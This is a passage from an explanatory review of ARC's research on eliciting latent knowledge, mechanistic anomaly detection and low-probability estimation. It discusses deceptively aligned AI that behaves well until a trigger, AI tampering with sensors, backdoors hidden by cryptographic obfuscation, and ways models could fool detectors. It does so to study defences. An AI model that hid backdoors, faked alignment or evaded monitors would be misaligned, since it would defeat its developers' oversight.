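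He also thought that ARC no longer had to divide limited resources between explanations. ARC now hopes to learn a single explanation of all of a model's structure during training. For a model with a trillion parameters, this explanation would be roughly the same size. Countless details of the model have no structure worth recording, and the estimator would work those out only when asked, more accurately with more computation.

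Christiano proposed preferring simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because it describes the outcome of everything the model computes. A search that penalizes complexity would therefore favour explanations that assume many small facts about the world and derive the model's behaviour from them. This is a good answer to Matolcsi's central example, because a deceptive model has to plan internally, and that planning is a computation ARC means to explain.

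ARC must still decide which facts about the world to model, including how outside tools such as a Python interpreter behave. Christiano suggested learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which should include anything the model could have learned in training. He also agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, ARC's method offers no guarantee about the new one.

Christiano acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi had asked how a partial explanation could cover the right parts, and ARC's answer is to aim for a complete one. If that works, most of his objections no longer apply. If finding a complete explanation takes far more resources than training the model, the plan fails before brute facts become relevant.

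ARC can test this on networks that do purely formal tasks, which involve no brute facts. In 2025, Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks doing different tasks of this kind, but much less impressed by an explanation of a single task. As of its 2026 overview, ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher who wrote the overview said continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

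## Would explanations be enough to tell honest predictions from tampering?

Even if ARC could find a complete explanation of a predictor, it would still have to use that explanation to decide, for each new plan, whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason. ARC could do this only if honest and tampered forecasts differ in a way that a computer can check in a reasonable time.

### Numbers that only look prime

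In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano looks for a case where two very different reasons lead to the same output and no efficient method can tell which one applies. His best example is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Compute the remainder of aⁿ after division by n.
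3. Pass n if the remainder equals a.

Every prime passes. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. Almost all other composite numbers also fail within a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it by coincidence: its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

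Someone who tests random numbers below a million will rarely notice the problem, since that range contains 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers. But suppose an AI searches the range for numbers that pass the test and also have some property P. If one prime in 100,000 has P, but one Carmichael number in ten does, the search will find about four Carmichael numbers and perhaps one prime. In the SmartVault, passing the test corresponds to a forecast in which the diamond looks safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering.

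Mathematicians can tell the two kinds of number apart. When aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the Rabin–Miller test halves the exponent and checks the remainder again. If n is prime, only remainders of 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the exponent 280 gives 1, but the exponent 140 gives 67. Since 67² = 8 × 561 + 1, the square of 67 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 isn't prime.

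So the example doesn't refute the claim that one can always tell distinct mechanisms apart, and Christiano knew of no example that did. He worried about how anyone would find the better test. People had the Fermat test long before they had the stronger, more complex ones, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. Training might likewise produce a predictor that forecasts both real and faked diamonds, but fail to find the test that separates them.

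Christiano hoped to describe a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and adding an instruction such as "randomise these parts". If this description took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the stronger test might be no harder than finding the weaker one. He chose prime numbers because they looked like the most hopeless case, so success there would have made him noticeably more optimistic.

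He guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. One reason to doubt the claim is that it covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences throughout mathematics. ARC had not found a counterexample, but this was only weak evidence for the claim, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample. A year earlier he had given a 50% chance to a worst-case solution, but that was an estimate of something different, since ELK might be solvable through some other feature of tampering even if the general claim is false.

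Something other than explanations would have to tell honest predictions from tampering. ARC had pointed out that if no efficient test can separate the two, there is no honest reporter for training to find. Interpretability then fails too, because researchers who understood the predictor would still have no efficient way to tell why it expects a good outcome. Methods such as debate might fail more safely, by producing AI that is less capable than a rival's.

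Christiano considered making the sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond. Other AI systems could help, and people could reject any plan whose records look slightly odd. But he found it frightening to rely on a balance of physical power against AI systems that would tamper if they could. A weaker version makes the sensors just robust enough that no plan tampers with them by accident. Any tampering would then be deliberate, so developers could look for the intention to tamper in the part of the AI that proposes plans. However, it is unclear why that part must be able to tell tampering from protecting the diamond if the predictor can't.

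His remaining suggestion was to define knowledge and then check that real systems know what they are doing. A diamond in a vault has a location, a shape and a history, whereas being prime is close to a bare fact about a number. An AI with a mechanical understanding of the vault may therefore never be in the same position as the Fermat test. But this suggestion requires a definition of knowledge, which ARC never had.

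### Detecting a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which a defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives:

1. The attacker chooses a range of possible inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. The rules pick a trigger x* at random from those inputs.
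3. The attacker builds a second function f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see the whole function and run it. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

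| Functions the attacker may use | Limit on the defender's computation | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension d | None | Only if ε is small compared with 1/d |
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Polynomial time | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Small decision trees, with uniformly random inputs | About one run of the tree | Yes, if ε is small enough |
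| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial time | No, under certain cryptographic assumptions |

The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of functions as the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With unlimited computation, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

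For example, if d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 answers has at most about a 20% chance of including one that the attacker changed. The prediction from an unchanged sample is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. After enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98% of games.

For decision trees, the defender instead only needs to check how deep a leaf the input reaches. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 30 about once in a billion times, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it reaches a leaf at least that deep at most about once in a million times. Because f* can disagree with f on very few inputs, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. A random trigger rarely does so in the original, f, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*.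 Of all the results, this comes closest to ARC's plan, because the defender judges the input by how the function computed its answer.

Such a check is harder to design for other functions. Thomas Read, whom Christiano and colleagues credit with the example, started from a formula that is true when the last two bits are both 1. He found a longer formula that gives the same answer on every input except the one that ends in 0 and has 1s everywhere else. With 100 bits, that is one input in about 10³⁰. On random inputs, every gate in the longer formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that examines each gate separately would find nothing unusual about that input. Rewriting the formula makes the oddity obvious, because one part of the new version is true only when the first 99 bits are all 1. So whether an anomaly is visible can depend on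 how the explanation is written.

The attacker can win for circuits in general. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and makes a copy of the key that works everywhere except on the trigger. The attacker then stores a wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the whole circuit, using a method that cryptographers know how to build from well-studied assumptions. The original and altered functions differ on only one input, but a defender limited to polynomial time does barely better than guessing.

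This result is a serious problem for hopes of a worst-case solution, because circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can. If the assumptions hold, no efficient method that sees only the finished model, including one based on explanations, can catch every backdoor. A short test for the trigger exists, since it only has to compare the input with x*, but the defender has no efficient way to get it from the circuit.

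The defender would win easily with the secret key. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that developers are better placed than the defender in the game, because they can watch all of training. The theorem therefore doesn't refute ARC's plan to build explanations during training, though nobody has shown that watching training would be enough.

The positive results transfer less well. An AI that only pretends to be cooperative will misbehave when it concludes that training is over, not on a random input. Learning a fresh model could also recreate the problem, since learning produced the original deceptive model. ARC thinks the voting defence probably exploits this flaw in the analogy.

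### Is there a normal reason at all?

The backdoor game defines exactly what the defender must detect. ARC has no such definition for the vault, and many of the objections in Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) start from this gap.

To avoid the gap, ARC often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation. A slow model T gives trustworthy answers after a long chain of reasoning, and a fast model U learns to give the same answers but might turn against its developers after training. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from T's. A detector has to catch anomalies in about the time U takes to answer, without running T.

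This might be possible, because U must contain much of what it takes to predict T's answers. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U with the parts of T that play the same role. But suppose T plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, while U is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move, yet Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in T's search. He concludes that T makes the question clearer but doesn't help answer it.

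Without T, developers must rely on examples of normal behaviour, which brings back the false alarms about new but honest defences. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary could accept such defences but exclude tampering. His colleagues expected only outlandish situations to cause false alarms, whereas he thought a robber with an unfamiliar drill might cause one. He added that this disagreement may not be meaningful until somebody has an algorithm.

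ARC's later answer probably grew out of its earlier fix with two sensors. If the AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but both cameras will still show the same thing. Half of a plan to tamper may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and reject the plan if any selection would make the cameras contradict each other.

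| The AI's full plan | A selection of its actions | What the cameras show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and guard the diamond | The door stays open and a robber takes the diamond | Both show an empty pedestal | Accepted, correctly |
| Take the diamond and fake both cameras | The AI fakes only camera A | They disagree | Rejected, correctly |
| Take the diamond and hire people to fake both cameras | The AI takes the diamond but hires nobody | Both show an empty pedestal | Accepted, wrongly |
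| Guard the diamond and both cameras against a robber who fakes cameras | The AI guards only camera A | They disagree once the robber has the diamond | Rejected, wrongly |

In the example of the hired people, ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of whole actions. Keeping "they fake camera A" while dropping "they fake camera B" would bring the contradiction back. Matolcsi never understood how this would work in general. An honest plan also succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he had no idea whether removing that fact would make the forecast contradictory.

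ARC acknowledged the mistake in the last row but had no solution. The objection is strong because the test rejects the plan even though the AI does exactly what its developers want. A practical problem is that 40 actions have more than a trillion possible selections, but Matolcsi expected an efficient search to handle that.

He also doubted that the proposal needs heuristic explanations. Researchers could instead delete or disturb parts of the AI's input or activations at random and look for contradictions, and he considered such experiments very promising. If he is right, the proposal may be useful even if ARC's theory fails, but it gives the theory little support.

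Matolcsi's last objection concerns an AI that behaves well in training only to gain power later. When it turns on its developers, it is arguably acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever helps it gain power. A narrower definition of the usual reason might catch the betrayal but would also cause more false alarms. The AI may even have done small subversive things during training, so betrayal would not be entirely new. He said he never understood why ARC expected a suitable definition to exist, though he did not claim that one is impossible.

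An ARC researcher who replied to his posts counted false alarms among the objections that worried them most. The researcher reported that Christiano still thought ARC could deal with them, but did not say how.

### Alice, Bob and existing detectors

While ARC worked on definitions, other researchers tested detectors that don't need them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can if a question mentions Alice, but follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. The researchers first gave the detector only easy questions with Alice, then tested whether it could recognise when a model was following the faulty rule on hard questions. This resembles ELK, where people can check only the easy cases.

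In EleutherAI's first experiments, a simple detector did very well, but it could have succeeded just by detecting the character's name. So the group used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names left out of their training data.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* (2024) compares mechanistic methods with baselines that use only activations. The baselines measure how far the activations are from those in the trusted examples. The mechanistic methods estimate how the model's answer would change if one replaced an internal component's output, for instance with its average. This gives a rough picture of which components the answer depends on.

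The score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the model Mistral 7B, EleutherAI found that the best baseline averaged 0.87 and the best mechanistic method 0.85. When detectors could also study the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, the best baseline scored 0.94 and the best mechanistic method 0.86. The mechanistic methods did much better than the baselines on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where one of them scored 0.93 and the leading baseline 0.57. But combining the two approaches did not significantly improve the results.

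Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so EleutherAI could also score the detectors on questions where both characters agree. These cases are closest to what ARC wants to detect, which is a familiar output produced for an unfamiliar reason. The leading baseline scored 0.87 on them, about the same as on the other questions, so the detectors were picking up more than unusual answers.

The results were much worse when the group moved to another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Johnston and colleagues report these averages across detectors:

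| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Whether a city's population exceeds a given number | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

This is partly because Llama adopted Bob's rules less strongly outside arithmetic, and on three tasks it didn't properly adopt them. But it did adopt them on the last two tasks in the table, and the detectors still did only about as well as guessing. The population task was also unusually hard, because nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and the hard ones "false", though the detectors still worked on Mistral. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

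These experiments show that a model can follow an unusual rule without current detectors finding its activations unusual. They are much weaker evidence about ARC's plan, because no detector had an explanation of the normal behaviour to compare with a new case. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, an earlier proposal for such work, describes the work as complementing ARC's theory without looking for a principled definition of "reasons". The cases are also artificial, since researchers wrote Bob's rules and a name in the question switches them on. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance on real tasks could differ systematically and might drop to chance.

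A newer detector does much better on backdoors. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many copies of a model with slightly altered weights. It measures each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's answer to that input as correct. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the copies, the answers probably depend on the same parts of the model. Otherwise, the detector flags the input.

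They trained the small language model Gemma 2 2B to reply with an insult whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their detector scored 0.98 on this backdoor, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. The method also separated the characters in EleutherAI's quirky models.

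Like ARC's plan, the method tests how well trusted cases account for a new output, but it measures a correlation and doesn't explain the output. It also needs examples with normal underlying reasons as well as normal answers, which Keenan and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to obtain. The theorem about circuits also still applies, because hiding from detectors that read activations is far easier to defeat than cryptographic scrambling.

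Their theoretical argument for why the method works assumes that a backdoor relies mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour. This is reasonable for a backdoor that someone added to a working model. But a predictor would probably use much of the same knowledge about light and cameras to forecast both real and faked footage of a diamond, so the two losses might rise and fall together even though the diamond is gone.

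## Does ARC's current research still aim to solve the problem?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works much less on anomaly detection than it did in 2022. Since 2025 it has mainly studied how to calculate a neural network's average output from its weights, hoping to predict rare disasters. Its researchers would still like to tell a safe diamond from a faked one, but this now comes late in their plans, and one of them lists the tool for it as optional.

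### Two uses for an explanation

In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a research map that gave two uses for heuristic explanations. One was ELK, and the other was alignment robustness, which means keeping a model that behaves well in training from failing badly in rare or unfamiliar situations. By then, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the strategies in its 2021 report.

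Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to help with both ELK and robustness, while ARC's other tool, low probability estimation (LPE), was meant to help with robustness. LPE requires a program that recognises a catastrophic output, but ELK concerns outcomes that people can't recognise from any evidence they have. In ELK's diamond example, estimating how often the camera will show an empty pedestal doesn't measure how often a fake diamond will hide a theft.

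### Estimating what is too rare to sample

The post *Low probability estimation in language models* defines the task with a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a program C that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is drawn from D,

even when random samples would probably contain no catastrophe at all. Such small probabilities matter because they can become much larger when a model meets new kinds of input.

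In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To make it misbehave, testers would have to forge news articles from 2032, and a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. With low probability estimation, they could instead randomise the president's name and other details, so that a few of the possible articles would trigger the bad behaviour. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. An estimator could detect this from the weights and report a small but real risk, even if nobody found an article that fires all three. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

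In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested simple versions of this idea on models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event, in which the model's top choice for the next word was a particular word, such as "tree". They picked words that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true answer, they ran the model about a billion times.

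The best method inspired by heuristic explanations splits the model's final internal state on each run into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Every first part can then be paired with every second part, so 100,000 runs yield 10 billion artificial cases. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a certain word, and an output appears only after prompts with that word. If it follows 1% of those prompts, its overall probability is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

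ARC's method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Hilton concluded that methods which search for bad inputs were performing best. This result is disappointing for ARC, but the method used only the network's last hidden layer, so it hardly tested what a full explanation could do. Searching for bad inputs also has a known weakness. If a model misbehaves only when a hash of its input begins with a long string of zeros, finding such an input could be infeasible.

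### Does this avoid ELK?

Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubted that the method would work and thought that one way of fixing it would raise the ELK problem again.

He imagines a model that does something terrible when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property occurs twice but never together with the others. If the properties were independent, all three would coincide in about eight prompts in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and the real figure could easily be one in 100,000, more than a million times higher. Analyzing the model alone can't reveal this correlation, because it depends on the people who write the prompts.

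ARC answered that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. This is reasonable if the danger is a model that waits for a signal before betraying its developers, because such a model must have some idea of how likely the signal is. But Matolcsi pointed out that extracting this probability from an unwilling model is much the same as extracting any other belief, such as the colour of a ball. He also couldn't see how tracking probabilities through a network over many inputs would help, since the belief would appear in the one case where the model makes its plan.

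This objection doesn't apply if ARC can calculate the probability of misbehaviour without identifying the model's own estimate, as in the three-neuron example. But it does show that "as well as the model knows" can't be the standard until somebody defines what a model knows, and that definition was already missing in 2021.

The choice of signal raises another difficulty. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution that developers could write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that the model misbehaves would be too small to influence training. An ARC researcher commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed this among the objections that worried them most. ARC hopes to allow distributions that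 developers can describe but not sample from, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". That would deal with this signal, but someone would still have to think of the signal first.

Matolcsi was more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal. Developers could train a model to lower the estimates without having to trust them, and they could try this with much simpler tools than ARC's.

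### The matching sampling principle

On 18 November 2025, in *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center said it had regrouped around the single goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. This goal is part of a plan for safe training in which developers would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several AI systems that investigate suspicious outputs together. They would search for input distributions on which the model often sets off the detector, and train the model to set it off less.

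This plan can fail in two ways. Catastrophes may be too rare to sample, which is the problem ARC set out to solve. The model may also learn to fool the detector, just as the SmartVault's AI might fool the camera. ARC put its answer to that in a footnote. Developers would add an anomaly detector A, which outputs 1 when the catastrophe detector stays silent for an unusual reason, and train the model to minimise the average of

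max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

So ELK was still part of the plan in late 2025, but the new goal did not address it.

ARC had already shown with its three one-in-a-million conditions that knowing a network's structure can replace about 10¹⁸ samples with three million. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is a general conjecture about such knowledge. It considers a type of network M with weights θ, which receives a random input x and a random context c that varies the question. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every tolerance ε, three things should then hold:

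- **Time.** G takes at most a fixed multiple of Time(M)/ε², which is the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- **Error.** Averaged over contexts, the squared error of G is no larger than sampling's: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- **Method.** G is mechanistic, meaning that it works deductively from the network's structure.

For example, suppose the network answers yes or no with equal probability, so the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network. Its average squared error must be at most 0.0001 × 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point.

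The context c is there so that π can't simply consist of the average output. Since π must be fixed before c is chosen at random, it has to describe the network well enough to answer many different questions.

A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why ARC believes the principle. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling reveals this gap after about 10,000 runs. If the gap is too large to be chance, it should have a reason. Several gates might share inputs, which π can point out. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then π only needs to identify those bits, and G can try all the combinations. If G has time for just 512 of them, it does only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC asks for an estimator that matches sampling, not one that always beats it by a wide margin.

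The principle gave ARC a numerical standard that a method can clearly fail, which its earlier theory lacked. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and the principle doesn't imply that anybody can find π.

### Random networks and trained ones

The main success so far is cumulant propagation on wide networks with random weights. In May 2026 ARC described this as part of the "base case" of something like a proof by induction, because every network has random weights before training begins. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. But they often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried hard to optimise the code.

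ARC has found mechanistic estimators for other random problems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers the chance that every output of a random one-layer network is switched on, and the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle. ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling on both. They compare less well with sampling on a third problem, the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s.

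None of these problems needs an explanation π, because random weights have no learned structure to point out. For trained networks, ARC hopes to update π at every step of training so that π tracks the correlations that training has made important. ARC expects this "inductive step" to be much harder. As of November 2025, it had made progress on the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but had not solved it.

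The gap is large even for tiny networks. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters and failed.

### A contest and a counterexample

In June 2026 ARC opened its work on random networks to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) asked entrants to write an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The warm-up used networks with 8 hidden layers of 256 units, and the first main phase used networks with 32 layers of the same width.

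A participant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarised the published methods when that phase closed on 18 August, with help from a language model. The score combined error with computation, and lower was better:

| Method | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| A cumulant method from Team Puffi | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling at carefully arranged inputs, also from Team Puffi | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
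| The leading entry, whose method was unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The organisers had removed two entries with even better scores, and had not yet announced results on the hidden test networks.

These scores don't contradict ARC's theorem, which is about networks that are very wide compared with their depth. The same participant found that, at a small budget, a basic cumulant method beat plain sampling at every width tested when the network had 12 layers, and roughly tied with it at the contest's width of 256 and depth of 32. The method kept its advantage to greater depths in wider networks. But real networks are often deep too, so the contest shows that the "base case" is still limited.

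The contest also shows that an algorithm can beat random sampling without explaining anything. Carefully arranged inputs cover the possibilities more evenly than random ones, but this approach still relies on untried inputs resembling the tried ones. ARC anticipated this and set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method it learned most from. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC said it was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in ones that rely heavily on sampling.

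ARC had hoped that a stronger conjecture would make such judgements unnecessary. The squared error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n samples. Adding up the errors for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a multiple of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which requires it to be slightly better than sampling. If so, researchers or AI systems could have searched for estimators with a finite total, a purely formal property, and might have found mechanistic ones that way.

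On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries a random function. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean. The version about ordinary computation is very likely false too, though disproving it may require an assumption from complexity theory. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

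Hilton and colleagues called this a small negative update on the principle and on ARC's overall agenda. That seems fair, since several of their estimators achieve a finite total and the conjecture was only a shortcut. But the result leaves ARC without a formal substitute for "mechanistic". They had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and considered that a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, which is needed to supply the missing definitions.

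### Why ARC wants to watch training

On 9 June 2026 the ARC researcher Michael Winer published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account rather than an official ARC statement. In the plan he describes, developers monitor training, record each new structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator calculates the probability of a catastrophe, and developers train the model to lower that probability.

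Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. It would help with models that deceive their developers or exploit flaws in how developers measure success. But he can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though the work is mostly on hold while they try to understand why models perform well at all.

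Anomaly detection is "optional" in that developers could do without it if they could write a catastrophe detector that no model can fool. Otherwise they would need it or something equivalent. Even so, ARC has not found another way to solve ELK. Its plan also needs a definition of good behaviour for the model to aim at, and Winer says that this requires telling a better world apart from one that only looks better to the user. This is the SmartVault problem. Winer calls defining good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda, and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test techniques for it for years.

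Monitoring training is a response to cryptographic scrambling, which also defeats the defender in ARC's backdoor game. Most cryptographers believe that a form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. With this form, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. Winer thinks that if somebody had scrambled a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC has to collect the explanation during training.

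This changes what "worst case" means. In 2021 the breaker could describe a finished predictor and ask how anyone would find an honest reporter for it. If the builder can see only the finished weights, the breaker can use scrambling as a strong counterexample to any method that depends on explaining them. ARC therefore wants the breaker to supply the whole training process too. This fits the original rules, since a solution was always supposed to be a way of training a model. But it offers no guarantee to someone who has only the weights of a model that others trained.

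In the Alignment Research Center's version of the matching sampling principle for this purpose, every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a fixed multiple of T's time and produces a good enough explanation. If E took as long as T, developers would pay twice as much for training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. This version limits the average error over the random choices made in training, so it could hold even if the explanation were badly wrong after a few unlucky runs. The 2021 standard required honesty however training turned out.

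The new plan keeps one important part of ELK. Winer expects the explanation to include every fact the model learns, even scientific facts that no person knows. If a model's plan depended on an unknown chemical that destroys the ozone layer, the estimated risk of catastrophe would take that into account. The human simulator fails where people lack such knowledge, so an overseer that has it would remove much of the danger. But the explanation would be a formal object for an algorithm to use, and perhaps as hard to read as the network itself. People asking whether the diamond is in the vault would still need a way to connect the explanation to their own concepts.

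### What the later odds are about

Since 2023, the people closest to this work have stated few numbers, and the numbers are about different things:

| Who and when | What the judgement is about | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Xu, July 2023 | ARC's plan for explanations and anomaly detection | No number, but failure was the most likely outcome |
| David Matolcsi, 2025 | ARC's ambitious plan as a whole | About 0% |
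| Other ARC researchers, according to Matolcsi in 2025 | The same plan | Usually 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | Whether gradient descent can find explanations as it finds models | Below 50% |
| Hilton and colleagues, December 2026 | The matching sampling principle and ARC's agenda | No number, but slightly less likely than before |

Hilton's verdicts in his 2024 reply to Vaintrob were about what form explanations should take, not about whether the plan will succeed.

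None of these judgements updates Christiano's 2021 estimate of a 50% chance that some worst-case solution to ELK is possible. The 10–20% range is for one research plan working, and that plan could fail even if a solution exists. Someone who still believed the 50% estimate, and thought ARC's plan had a 30% chance of succeeding if a solution exists and no chance otherwise, would give the plan a 15% chance. Someone could therefore give the lower figures without having changed their mind about ELK itself.
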